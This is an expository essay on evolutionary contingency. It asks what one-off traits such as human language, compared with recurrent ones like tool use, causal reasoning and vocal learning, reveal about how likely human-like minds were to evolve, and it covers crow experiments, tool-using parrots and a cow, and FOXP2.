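# What Traits That Evolved Only Once, Such as Human Language, Show About the Contingency of Minds

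## Why would it matter that a trait evolved only once?

Some biological traits have evolved independently many times, and others appear to have evolved only once. Tool use is a recurrent trait. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) points out that crows and some non-primate mammals use tools, as apes do. Human language looks like a one-off innovation, meaning a trait that, as far as anyone knows, originated in a single lineage. In *The Big Bang*, a chapter of *The Language Instinct* (1994), Steven Pinker sorts other animals' communication systems into a fixed set of calls, a signal that varies along a scale (the livelier the bee's dance, the richer the food), and random variations on a theme, as in birdsong. In human language, by contrast, speakers combine words by rule into an unlimited number of sentences, and listeners can work out what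 a new sentence means from its parts and their arrangement.

Whether a trait evolved once or many times bears on how likely human-like minds were to appear. If an ability has evolved repeatedly from different starting points, it would probably evolve again. An ability that evolved only once in roughly four billion years looks more like a fluke that might not have happened if history had gone slightly differently. However, this inference can go wrong in several ways.

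Traits are homologous when they are similar because they were inherited from a common ancestor. A bat's wing, a seal's flipper and a human hand do very different jobs, but their bones match in number and connection because all three evolved from the same ancestral forelimb. Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in different lineages. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved separately in cats and in a group of pouched mammals called thylacosmilids. Some biologists use "convergence" only for distant relatives and call the same process in close relatives "parallel" evolution. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) uses "convergence" for both, since the line between them is often unclear. An independent origin is one case of a lineage acquiring a trait on its own, without inheriting or copying it from another lineage. Pinker puts the number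 of independent origins of the eye at about forty.

However, independence comes in degrees. In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver (2007) points out that the lineages that evolved eyes shared an ancestor that almost certainly had proto-eyes, along with light-sensitive proteins and the genes for building them. He estimates that these lineages have been separate for only roughly 12 percent of life's history. Forty origins of eyes on Earth are therefore weaker evidence about eyes on another planet than forty fully independent origins would be.

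The number of living species that have a trait is also a poor guide to how many times it evolved. The philosopher T. Y. William Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, notes that a trait may have evolved several times and survived in only one lineage. The fact that only humans have language therefore does not show that language originated only once.

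### What "contingent" means

An outcome is contingent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two meanings of contingency. One is unpredictability, meaning that the same ancestors in the same environment could give rise to different descendants, because mutations arise at random and in a random order. The other is causal dependence, meaning that where a lineage ends up depends on where it started and what happened to it on the way.

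Beatty explains causal dependence by contrast with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position carries no trace of its past. Whales lack legs, as fish do, but they still have rudimentary pelvises from their four-legged ancestors. Together, the two ideas give a fuller definition, in which earlier states were necessary for the outcome (or nearly so) but did not guarantee it.

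McConwell and Currie explain in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that when philosophers call an outcome "unpredictable", they can mean that a particular set of processes, such as natural selection in a given environment, does not settle which outcome occurs. They do not use the word to mean that people lack information, and it need not mean that physics leaves the future open.

An experiment with bacteria shows that evolution can be unpredictable even when populations start out the same and live in the same surroundings. Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from identical cells and kept them in identical conditions. The growth medium contained citrate, a chemical the bacteria could not use as food. After 30,000 generations, none of the twelve had evolved the ability to use it. By 31,500 generations one had, and Blount and colleagues report that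 it was still the only one after more than 65,000.

The laboratory had also frozen samples every 500 generations, so the team could thaw ancestors of the successful population and rerun its evolution. The ability arose repeatedly in these reruns, as Beatty recounts in a later post, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*. This is an example of causal dependence, because earlier mutations had made the ability possible.

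So the same trait was very improbable from the original cells and much less so from their descendants. A claim that a trait's origin was improbable therefore needs to specify a starting point. The chances of language evolving could be very different from the first animals than from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Wong calls the set of histories under consideration the "modal range", and argues that a claim about contingency has no definite content until someone specifies that range.

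### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the question its best-known form in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding "life's tape" to the time of the Burgess Shale animals, about half a billion years ago, and letting it run again. Gould suspected that survival through the extinctions that followed depended more on luck than on competitive ability, and that *Pikaia*, the first known member of the group that includes the vertebrates, could easily have died out. In that case there might have been no vertebrates and no people. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* reproduces a passage in which Gould called the chance of anything like human intelligence on a second run "vanishingly small".

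Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who studied the same fossils, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution*, Conway Morris (2003) argues from many examples of convergence, including the hovering flight of moths and hummingbirds and the silk of spiders and insects. His lecture abstract on the University of Edinburgh's *Life's Solution* (2024) page adds carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that has evolved at least five times. He reasons that if unrelated lineages keep evolving the same solutions, the outcomes of evolution are broadly predictable. According to the University of Cambridge's account of his position, this holds for any Earth-like planet, where limbs, brains and intelligence would be "almost guaranteed".

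Experiments and field comparisons since then have partly supported each of them. Blount and colleagues conclude that closely related lineages repeat one another surprisingly often, and that different outcomes become more likely as lineages drift further apart. This general finding doesn't settle whether any particular trait was contingent or close to inevitable. The palaeontologist Mike Foote, in *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of an earlier Conway Morris book, asked which features of life's history were practically inevitable, which were highly contingent, and how anyone could know the difference. A long list of traits that evolved repeatedly cannot answer those questions for language, which evolved only once.

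### The argument from a single origin

In a 1995 exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which Lineweaver quotes, the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that if intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved more often. Sagan had said that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid. Mayr replied that of more than 28 phyla of animals, intelligence had evolved in one, the chordates, and doubtfully in the cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives). Among the thousands of subdivisions of the chordates, high intelligence had evolved only in the primates, and only in a small part of those.

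Spelled out for a single trait such as language, the reasoning runs:

1. The trait originated once.
2. It originated only once because its origin was improbable.
3. The trait is central to human-like minds.

Therefore human-like minds are contingent: history could easily have gone on without producing them.

Premise 1 is a claim about animals, living and extinct, and new evidence could overturn it. Premise 2 does most of the work. Wong offers the most explicit defence of the step towards it. Suppose evolution were robust, so that a given environment reliably produced a given trait and similar environments kept recurring. Then traits should recur too, and a trait that does not recur is a sign that one of those suppositions is false. In terms of probability,

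Pr(one-off | evolution is contingent) > Pr(one-off | evolution is robust),

and by the usual rule for comparing hypotheses, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. This is a sound reason to count a one-off as some evidence for contingency. It does not say how much. Wong concedes that nobody can yet put exact figures on the two sides, and a trait can also appear just once for reasons that have little to do with long odds, for instance because the first lineage to acquire it shut out the rest.

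Sagan's position challenges premise 3. He said he was looking for the functional equivalent of humans, meaning any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope. There might be many routes to such a creature, and their combined probability could be substantial even if each is unlikely. If he is right, language could be a fluke and telescope-builders could still be common. The argument therefore works only if "central" means that no other trait could have done the same job, which is much harder to show than that language matters a great deal to people.

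Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, made a more direct case for inevitability. He told Lineweaver that brains had grown steadily more capable throughout the fossil record. Lineweaver's answer is that anyone who picks the most extreme feature of a living species and traces it backwards will find a trend leading up to it. In the elephant's lineage, noses grew longer for 200 million years, but nobody concludes that evolution favours long noses. This rebuts the argument from the trend along the human line, but it doesn't establish contingency. The philosopher Russell Powell accepts that human-like intelligence is contingent but thinks that simpler minds evolve readily.

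### Unique under what description?

Elephants come up often in this literature. Pinker parodies the debate over language by imagining biologists who are themselves elephants and are obsessed with the trunk. Some insist that the hyrax, a small relative, nearly has a trunk because it has nostrils, while others insist that the trunk must have appeared all at once. The philosophers of science Andrew Buskell and Adrian Currie use the trunk as a real example, to show that whether a trait is unique depends on how one describes it.

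Whether the elephant's trunk is unique depends on how it is described. If it is described as a proboscis, a flexible tube of nose and upper lip that helps an animal grasp food, it is not unique, because tapirs have one too. A more detailed description sets it apart. An elephant can curl its trunk around a log weighing over 300 kilograms and pick up a peanut with the finger-like tip, while a tapir's snout works more like a bendy shovel. Both descriptions are accurate. Once a researcher has fixed the description and the range of animals to compare, whether anything else fits is a matter of fact.

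Whether a trait counts as convergent or as having evolved only once depends on how finely it is described. Biologists call this the problem of grain. Wong's example is the peregrine falcon. Many animals can fly and many have wings, but the falcon's pointed, stiff-feathered wings may well be unique to it.

Whether language evolved only once also depends on how the trait is defined. Bees, birds and monkeys all communicate, in the sense of sending signals that affect what others do, so communication is not unique to humans. But only humans appear to have an open-ended system that builds new meanings by combining words. Researchers can also ask whether the parts of language are unique to humans, such as perceiving speech sounds, learning words, and putting one phrase inside another. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) expect that such questions will seldom have yes-or-no answers, and that the answers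 will often be mixtures of shared and unique attributes.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2004) argues in *Kanzi, evolution, and language* that calling a trait uniquely human is a very strong claim, because it implies that the trait itself, and not just the human version of it, arose after the human line split from the other apes. Wholly new traits are rare. By Lloyd's count, the blue whale's descent from a small hedgehog-like mammal produced only two features that were not modifications of existing ones, the baleen and the fins on its back and tail. Lloyd thinks the basic capacities behind language are modified ape capacities. Pinker disagrees about what apes such as Kanzi can do, though he too expects that evolution built language partly from older primate brain circuits. On either view, the claim that language originated once could be true of the finished system but false of much that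 went into it.

The argument from a single origin works only if the trait has the same description in all three premises. If language is described broadly, as the sharing of information, it is obviously important to human-like minds but no longer unique. Its uniqueness is easy to defend under a narrow description, such as a list of particular grammatical devices, but anyone making the argument then has to explain why a mind could not do perfectly well without those devices. The argument needs a description in between, under which the trait is both unique and indispensable.

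### Explaining something that happened once

A unique trait may also be impossible to explain. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker has argued that science explains events as instances of regularities, and that nobody can test a regularity with one case. The researchers Smith and Wood similarly argue that many human traits have no proper comparison, so many questions about their evolutionary origins are unrealistic to ask.

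Buskell and Currie reply that this overlooks one of the two kinds of comparison biologists make. The first is between events of the same type, such as the origin of a proboscis in tapirs and in elephants. The second follows a causal pathway, comparing a lineage with its ancestors, its relatives and the traces it has left behind. When a trait evolved only once, biologists can't make close comparisons of the first kind, but they can still study fossils, living relatives or ancient climates.

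The elephant's trunk has two rival explanations. On one hypothesis, it is an extreme version of a common adaptation. As plant-eating mammals get bigger, so do their mouths, and each bite takes in more twig and less leaf. Many compensate with longer soft mouthparts, such as the moose's lip and the giraffe's tongue, and elephants went furthest. On the other hypothesis, the ancestors of elephants lived in water, as their relatives the manatees still do. The trunk would then have begun as a snorkel and later proved useful for grasping on land. Buskell and Currie know of no study that tests one hypothesis against the other. The trunk is equally unusual on both, but each includes claims about habitat and ancestry that evidence could support or undermine.

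For premise 2, the choice between explanations like these matters more than the number of times a trait evolved. More of the same selection might well produce a trait again if it lies at the far end of a common trend, but a trait that came from a chain of particular events would need the whole chain to happen again. Researchers have explained human teaching in both ways. Some see it as an extreme version of what meerkats do when they give their pups dead scorpions, then live ones without stings, then intact ones. Buskell and Currie judge that the evidence instead supports a chain of events in a lineage that was already highly social and already used tools.

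The philosopher Jonathan Kaplan has objected to Buskell and Currie's optimism on the grounds that every other member of the human branch is extinct, which leaves few close relatives to compare. Buskell and Currie answer that artefacts fill some of the gap and that researchers keep finding new relatives, such as the Denisovans. That is a fair answer about explaining how language evolved, but it doesn't settle how likely language was to evolve. A well-reconstructed pathway can show how language came about in one lineage, but it cannot by itself show how many lineages started on a similar path without reaching language. Estimating that number requires comparing separate evolutionary events, if not the origins of language as a whole, then those of the abilities that went into it.

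## Which cognitive abilities have evolved many times?

Tool use is the usual example of a cognitive ability that has evolved repeatedly, and writers often cite causal reasoning, the understanding of what makes things happen, as another. If either ability turned out to be rarer than people suppose, or to have come from a single ancestor, language would look less exceptional. Researchers have studied both closely and found stronger evidence of repeated evolution for tool use than for causal reasoning.

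### What counts as a tool

Biologists want a definition of tool use that works for wasps as well as apes. Under the usual definition, an animal uses a tool when it handles an unattached object as an extension of its body to achieve a goal. *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling reveal parrot tool use* (Bastos, Claessens and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to parrots. A parrot scratching its neck with a moulted feather qualifies, but one rubbing its neck on a fixed perch is at best a "borderline" case.

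Tool users under this definition belong to four phyla, or major divisions of the animal kingdom. *Tool use as adaptation* (Biro, Haslam and Rutz, 2013) lists nine classes within them: mammals, birds, fish, octopuses, snails, insects, spiders, crabs and sea urchins. Chimpanzees fish for termites with stems, and capuchin monkeys crack palm nuts with stones. New Caledonian crows pull beetle larvae out of wood with sticks. Octopuses wedge oysters open with coral, and digger wasps pound their burrows closed with stones. Some wrasses, a family of reef fish, smash shellfish against rocks, but they don't move the rock, so they might not count as tool users under a strict reading of the definition.

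Nobody knows exactly how many times tool use evolved. Biro and colleagues report that within several of the nine classes, estimates range from one independent origin to several tens. *Why is tool use rare in animals?* (Hunt, Gray and Taylor, 2013) compared the number of origins in each group with its number of species. Primates had the highest ratio, about ten times that of birds, which came second, according to *Data-Driven Inference Reveals Distinct and Conserved Dynamic Pathways of Tool Use Emergence* (Johnston and Røyrvik, 2020). Some of these origins are about as independent as any in animal evolution. The last common ancestor of wasps, octopuses and chimpanzees lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small wormlike creature that had no way to hold a tool.

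Whether a wasp using a stone and a chimpanzee fishing for termites with a stem share the same trait depends on how finely we divide traits. In the 1960s K. R. L. Hall argued that people group the two together only because both look a little like what humans do. Researchers have since separated stereotyped tool use, which varies little between members of a species and takes little learning, from flexible tool use, which individuals adjust to circumstances. The antlion, an insect larva that waits at the bottom of a sand pit, throws sand at its prey the same way every time. *Robot tool use*, a survey for roboticists, traces this to an older habit of flicking sand to maintain the pit.

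The boundary between stereotyped and flexible tool use is blurry. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, point out that New Caledonian crows start using basic stick tools even if they have never seen another bird use one, so they must inherit some of the behaviour. Yet captive adults that already use sticks do not make the barbed, tapering tools that some wild crows cut from pandanus leaves, and young wild crows seem to learn to make these from their parents. Human tool use is also hard to classify, because it is flexible even though babies begin hammering with objects at about six months and the human wrist and thumb suit stone tools unusually well.

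Flexible tool use still recurs when counted alone. It appears in apes and monkeys and in crows and parrots, although the ancestors of birds and mammals parted more than 300 million years ago. The Goffin's cockatoo, a parrot, has a beak that suits husking seeds but makes holding a stick awkward. Captive birds have nonetheless worked out individual grips, some with the tongue and some with a foot, and a few wild ones in the Tanimbar islands of Indonesia make whole sets of tools. Colbourne and Auersperg conclude that the cockatoos have no inherited specialisation for tool use, because only some individuals use tools and each does so in its own way. The cockatoos presumably evolved a more general capacity that sometimes leads to tool use.

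To look for a common pattern in how animals acquired tool use, Johnston and Røyrvik estimated the order in which each group of animals had probably acquired 22 kinds of it. Simple ways of moving objects, such as throwing, dragging and reaching, tended to come early. Pounding and wiping, which exploit the properties of one object to act on another, came later, and cutting came last. The order was nearly the same whether they assumed that related groups had inherited their shared habits or that every group had acquired its habits separately. A common order is what Conway Morris would expect, at least at this coarse level of detail. However, they inferred this history from which habits are common today, and they assumed that a lineage never loses a kind of tool use.

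### Why so few species use tools

Tool use has evolved many times but is rare, occurring in under 1 percent of identified animal genera according to Biro and colleagues. In 2008 Hansell and Ruxton proposed that this is because few animals live in circumstances where a tool would give them an advantage. Hunt and colleagues call this the lack-of-utility hypothesis and reject it. They argue that termites and wood-boring larvae are rich food that would be extremely hard to extract without tools, so there are far more opportunities to use tools than species that do.

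Some field data support them. Bearded capuchins that open palm nuts with stones take in 46 percent more calories. On Santa Cruz in the Galápagos, woodpecker finches in the arid zone catch half their prey with tools during dry periods, whereas finches in the wet cloud forest, where prey is easier to find on the surface, seldom use tools. But more food may not lead to more offspring. In Shark Bay, Australia, researchers found no difference in the number of calves produced by bottlenose dolphins that protect their snouts with sponges while foraging and those that never do. Biro and colleagues knew of no other study that had directly measured how tool use affects reproduction. Limited usefulness may therefore explain more of the rarity of tool use than Hunt and colleagues allow.

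Their own explanation is that stereotyped tool use can evolve only in an animal that already does something very similar with objects in the same context. The digger wasp's ancestors presumably placed stones on their burrows before any of them pounded with one. Carrying twigs to a nest is not close enough to using tools for foraging, because the context is different. Flexible tool use instead requires fine control of objects, enough processing capacity, and at least a basic idea that a tool can affect a target. Few lineages meet either set of conditions. This is the same kind of causal dependence seen in Lenski's bacteria.

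Colbourne and Auersperg object that none of the proposed mental requirements is unique to tool users, and that none reliably predicts which species will use tools. They suggest that tool users share an urge to put objects together for its own sake. In a comparison of 74 primate species, the two groups that used tools most also handled objects in the most complex ways, and a later study of 36 species found a similar pattern. Chimpanzees play with objects more than bonobos and gorillas do, and they use far more tools in the wild. The correlation is suggestive, but the causation could partly run the other way, since a species that depends on tools has good reason to handle objects.

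Learning is also expensive. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, work out how long an animal would take to find a useful sequence of actions by blind exploration. If it has *m* behaviours, tries sequences *l* steps long, and *r* of those sequences bring a reward, then

expected number of tries = *m*^*l* / *r*.

If an animal has ten behaviours and only one sequence of them brings a reward, finding a three-step sequence takes about 1,000 tries and finding a ten-step sequence takes about 10 billion. Inherited tendencies and the example of others can reduce the number of tries, but it remains high. Young chimpanzees need nearly four years to combine the five basic actions of nut cracking in an order that works. For a short-lived animal, a long sequence might never be worth the effort of finding it.

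Many animals can use tools but don't do so in the wild, or biologists haven't seen them do it. Observers have seen very few wild gorillas with tools, yet in a survey of a dozen zoos nearly all the gorillas reportedly used them. No one has recorded rooks using tools in the wild, but in captivity they both use and make them. Captive animals have spare time, plenty of objects and sometimes people to learn from. The 1 percent figure therefore counts only species that have been seen using tools, and the number that could use them is higher.

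Tool use still counts as recurrent. Over a million living animal species are known, so a trait can evolve dozens of times even if any single lineage is very unlikely to acquire it. Language is unusual even among such traits because it evolved only once.

### Parrots, a cow and other recent finds

Bastos and colleagues tried to measure how much tool use biologists had missed in parrots. The scientific literature had recorded it in 11 of the world's 398 parrot species. The team searched YouTube and found 100 videos of pet parrots scratching themselves with loose objects, most often a moulted feather. These added 17 species, bringing the total to 28. The team then built a statistical model that treated each published paper or video about a species as one more chance to have seen it use a tool, and accounted for brain size, diet and ancestry. The model estimated that about 26 more species have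 an undetected capacity for tool use, which would mean that between 11 and 17 percent of parrot species can use tools. To check the model, the team hid the evidence for one known tool user at a time, and it still ranked 18 of 25 as likely tool users.

All the new cases involve captive birds scratching themselves, and nobody has reported a wild parrot doing the same. Pet parrots often have no companion to preen the backs of their heads, so they may have a need that wild parrots lack. Bastos and colleagues reply that a need can bring out a capacity only if the animal already has it.

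In January 2026, researchers also reported tool use in a cow. Veronika is a 13-year-old family pet in the Austrian town of Nötsch im Gailtal, and her owner had noticed years earlier that she picked up sticks to scratch herself. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that the biologists Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg gave her a deck brush and recorded how she used it. She lifted it with her tongue and held it in her teeth. She scrubbed the thick skin of her back and rump vigorously with the bristles, and pushed the smooth end of the handle gently against her udder and belly. Over 70 trials, she used the brush end 2.5 times as often as the handle, Osuna-Mascaró told the German broadcaster DW. Researchers had consistently documented the use of two ends of one object for different jobs only in humans and chimpanzees.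 Christian Nawroth, a farm-animal researcher who took no part in the study, found it "very convincing", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*.

Other finds have been less surprising. *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (2025) confirmed tool use in the house crow and added the Sunda crow to the list of known tool users. In November 2026, the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Scientists Discover Chimpanzee Tool Use Farther South in Africa Than Ever* (2026) announced that chimpanzees in Tanzania's Loasi Forest Reserve use grass and bark tools to extract termites. This extends the known range of chimpanzee tool use but does not add another evolutionary origin.

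Veronika invented her technique as an individual, whereas a whole species of digger wasp inherits its pounding, so she shouldn't be counted as another independent origin of tool use. Osuna-Mascaró doesn't think she is "the Einstein of cows". He suspects that many cattle could do the same in a setting as stimulating as hers, and that the underlying capacity may be ancient. If so, each new discovery of a tool-using mammal makes the behaviour look more common but also suggests that the capacity behind it evolved fewer times.

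### Three kinds of causal ability

An animal can use a tool without knowing why it works. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which woodpecker finches were given physical puzzles that involved no tools, such as a box with a lid. Finches that use tools did no better than those that don't. A follow-up found that small tree finches, a related species that uses no tools, did equally well. But New Caledonian crows outperformed a relative that uses no tools.

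Causal reasoning therefore needs its own tests, and the term covers at least three abilities. Suppose an animal lived beside a barometer. It might learn that a falling needle and a storm go together. It might also predict the effects of its own actions, and so know that pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Finally, it might infer a hidden cause, the drop in air pressure that moves the needle and brings the storm. An animal could have the first ability without the other two, and the abilities are hard to tell apart in most experiments.

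### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a jug until the water rises within reach. In the laboratory version, food floats in a tube, out of the bird's reach, and the bird usually chooses between two tubes or two kinds of object. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* recounts that when Bird and Emery tested rooks, the birds picked large stones over small ones and dropped them into water more than into sawdust. A later experiment tested only four Eurasian jays, and two of them took no interest. The other two learned over 15 trials to drop significantly more stones into the water than into the sawdust, and they soon preferred objects that sink.

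In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014), New Caledonian crows passed four of six problems. They chose water over sand, sinking objects over floating ones, solid objects over hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level over one with a low level. They failed when they had to consider the tube's width and when they were given a U-shaped apparatus. In that apparatus, the food floated in a tube too narrow for stones, and a concealed pipe joined it to one of two wider tubes, so the bird had to drop stones into the connected wide tube to raise the water in the narrow one.

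A few months later, *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) reported the first evidence of a non-human animal solving the U-tube, using altered equipment. The crows could also tell tubes of different volumes apart. But the study found no support for the idea that the birds had inferred the hidden connection. A bird can solve the U-tube by noticing that food rises in one tube after stones go into another, without realizing that a pipe connects them.

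*Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* lists great-tailed grackles and California scrub-jays among the species tested, and *Performance of Azure-winged magpies in Aesop's fable paradigm* reports tests on azure-winged magpies. Apart from the grackle, all these birds belong to the crow family, so the many species tested represent very few independent lineages. Great apes are a more distant comparison. Some of them spit water into a tube to float a peanut within reach. According to *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks*, only a small proportion of four-year-old children realise that they can use water this way, compared with up to 75 percent of eight-year-olds.

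### The trial-and-error objection

In 2017 Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind reanalysed the published experiments with birds. They pointed out that the usual statistics pooled all of a bird's choices, so nobody could tell whether it had understood the problem from the start or had improved along the way. When they measured initial preference and improvement separately, they found a good deal of improvement and only a few cases of an initial preference. They concluded that the experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning but no causal understanding.

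Lind and Jon-And explain that, in the theory behind this view, an animal has two kinds of memory. One stores how rewarding an action is in a given situation, and the other stores how good it is to be in that situation. A neutral sight that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself, and psychologists call it a conditioned reinforcer. For a crow, the sight of food getting closer would be one. A stone that falls into water brings the food a little nearer, which rewards the choice at once, while a stone that falls on sand doesn't move the food. The crow will therefore come to prefer the water without understanding displacement. Lind and Jon-And say that models of this type reproduce how animals acquire tool use and even apparent planning, and they raise the same objection to claims that crows grasp recursion.

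Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) had already published what is probably the best reply, in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*. They gave crows a version of the task in which the link between an object and the reward was arbitrary instead of causal. If the crows were only learning associations, they should have learned this version too, but they didn't. Some crows also threw away useless objects before seeing their effect on the water. Taylor and colleagues concluded that association alone could not explain the results.

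This shows that the crows learned selectively, but not that they understood. Animals learn some links far more readily than others. Rats, for example, quickly learn to avoid a taste that came before nausea but are very slow to avoid a light that did, and few people would say that rats understand digestion. The crows' preferences for particular objects are another problem, because a crow that prefers heavy objects will seem to understand sinking. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks* found that such preferences affect the choices of crows but not of children.

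Gradual improvement does not by itself rule out understanding, however, because children between four and seven also seem to learn the right answers over about five trials. The water tests are also not the only evidence. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, eight crows received short pieces that could fit together, none of them long enough to reach the food. Four crows joined pieces into a working tool without being trained to combine them, and one went on to make tools of three and four parts. Direct reinforcement can't explain a bird's first success, because the bird has not yet been rewarded for combining pieces. The researchers call the mental processes involved "opaque for now", which seems right. The crows seem to be somewhere between blind trial and error and an understanding of cause.

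### Interventions and hidden causes

The best-known evidence that an animal can predict the effect of its own intervention comes from rats. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light came before a tone and, in separate trials, before food. The tone and the food were therefore both effects of the light. When the rats later heard the tone, they poked their noses into the food hole, which makes sense if they took the tone to mean that the light had been on. The experimenters then added a lever that sounded the tone. Rats that produced the tone themselves searched for food much less. Other rats had been trained with the tone before the light, so that the tone led to the light and the light to food. These rats searched as much after sounding the tone themselves as after only hearing it.

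In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation, that a rat busy pressing the lever has less time to search the food hole. This should also have reduced searching in the comparison condition, where the rats had the same lever, so the argument depends on how reliable the difference between the two conditions is. If the original result holds, rats distinguish what they have done from what they have only observed, though the result would still cover only one species.

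Alex Taylor's group gave New Caledonian crows a harder test in 2014. The crows first saw that an event produced a reward, then had the chance to cause it with an action they had not used for it before. Two-year-old children succeeded but the crows did not, although these crows make complex tools in the wild. Ivo Jacobs and colleagues disputed the conclusion the following year, and Taylor's group replied that there was still no conclusive evidence of a crow creating a new intervention of this kind.

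The failure affects how to interpret other crow behaviour. Some New Caledonian crows spontaneously drop stones onto a collapsible platform to release food. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* considers three explanations. The bird may be trying to reach the platform with the stone, and letting go when the stone proves too short. It may have learned that touching the platform with its beak leads to food, and have generalised this to touching it with stones. Or it may understand that contact makes the platform collapse. The paper takes the crows' trouble with interventions as some evidence against the third explanation.

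The main evidence on whether birds infer hidden causes also comes from New Caledonian crows. In a 2012 experiment by Taylor, Rachael Miller and Russell Gray, eight crows watched a stick poke out from behind a screen, close to where they had to put their heads to feed. Sometimes a person had walked behind the screen beforehand and left afterwards, and sometimes nobody had. The crows were warier about feeding when they had seen no one leave, as though they had attributed the stick's movement to the person when there was one. Critics replied that all the birds had gone through the two conditions in the same order, and that a departing human may simply signal that danger has passed. *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* reports a subtler inference, in which crows judged how heavy objects were by watching them in a breeze. Weight is invisible, but an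 animal could also learn from experience that things that sway tend to be light.

Of the three abilities, only learning that events go together can safely be said to have evolved many times. Insects, octopuses, fish, birds and mammals all do it. They may all have inherited its simplest form from a common ancestor, but Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have argued that a much richer form, in which animals learn about new compound stimuli and build long chains of actions, evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. The evidence that animals predict the effects of their own interventions comes mainly from rats, which are mammals like us, and the results from crows are disputed. The evidence that birds infer hidden causes comes from a single species, and the experimental results have simpler explanations. Either of these last two abilities may still turn out to have evolved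 several times.

Even for tool use, origins that look independent can reflect shared ancestry. From the scientific literature alone, Bastos and colleagues estimated an 8 percent probability that the common ancestor of the white cockatoos could use tools. When they added the videos and allowed for species that nobody has watched closely, the estimate rose to 81 percent, with an interval from 23 to 99. *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* raises the same possibility for the whole crow family, but describes common inheritance as the less likely explanation there.

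## Which parts of human language have appeared in other animals?

Language as a whole has appeared only in humans, but some of its component abilities have appeared in other animals. In *What enables human language*, Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025) treat language as a set of abilities, each with its own evolutionary history. They compare language with the eye, which evolved as older structures changed and combined in new ways. They reject "silver bullet" theories, in which a single change, such as one mutation, gave humans language. They think the parts probably took shape over hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions.

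They look closely at three of these abilities, without claiming that the list is complete: learning to make new sounds, organising signals into systematic structures, and the social behaviour that supports communication, including a drive to share information. The three have appeared in quite different animals, so the answer to whether language evolved only once is different for each ability.

### Learning to make new sounds

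Vocal learning here means the ability to add to or change one's own sounds after hearing others. Children need this ability to learn the sounds and words of a spoken language. A dog can learn when to bark without it, because the dog does not learn to make a new sound.

The ability to learn sounds by imitation is weak in humans' closest relatives and stronger in some more distant ones. Monkeys and apes raised alone, or by another species, still grow up making largely normal calls for their own species, according to *Vocal imitations and production learning by Australian musk ducks (Biziura lobata)*. Janik and Knörnschild (2021), in *Vocal production learning in mammals revisited*, find the clearest evidence among mammals in four groups: cetaceans (whales and dolphins), pinnipeds (seals and their relatives), elephants and bats. Some species in these groups have copied artificial sounds or human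 speech. Among birds, songbirds, parrots, hummingbirds and the Australian musk duck learn their sounds.

These animals are scattered across the evolutionary tree, among many relatives that do not learn their sounds. If the ability evolved only once in birds, a great many groups must have lost it. *Vocal learning in animals and humans* instead cites the musk duck, the only member of its order known to learn sounds, as support for several separate origins. In *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, Ten Cate (2021) points out that the ancestor of all songbirds probably already had the ability, so the thousands of living songbird species count as one origin.

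The count also depends on how strictly researchers define vocal learning. Primates, mole-rats, goats and mice sometimes adjust a call to sound more like a companion's, though Janik and Knörnschild say the mechanism is unclear. Under a loose definition that includes these adjustments, human vocal learning might have started from something other primates also have. Under a strict definition, humans are the only primates that clearly qualify, and vocal learning evolved repeatedly, in the human line and several others.

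Vocal learning is also less essential to language than it may seem, because sign languages don't use it. Babies who grow up with a sign language babble with their hands, much as hearing babies babble with their voices and young songbirds practise a quiet, disorderly "subsong". So a lineage without vocal learning could not have evolved speech, but it might still have evolved language through gesture.

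### FOXP2 and the reuse of old genes

When two lineages evolve an ability separately, it may still depend on genes or other traits they both inherited from a common ancestor. In vocal learning, the best evidence for this comes from the gene FOXP2.

Geneticists linked the gene FOXP2 to speech in 2001 by studying three generations of a family known as KE. About half its members had trouble coordinating the mouth and face movements of speech and difficulty producing and understanding language. A change to one DNA letter in FOXP2 caused the disorder. The gene encodes a protein that regulates other genes, and *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* describes cell experiments in which the family's version of the protein bound less readily to its DNA targets. Researchers have since found at least 28 more people, in 17 families, with damaging single-letter changes to the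 gene, and speech problems are the most common result.

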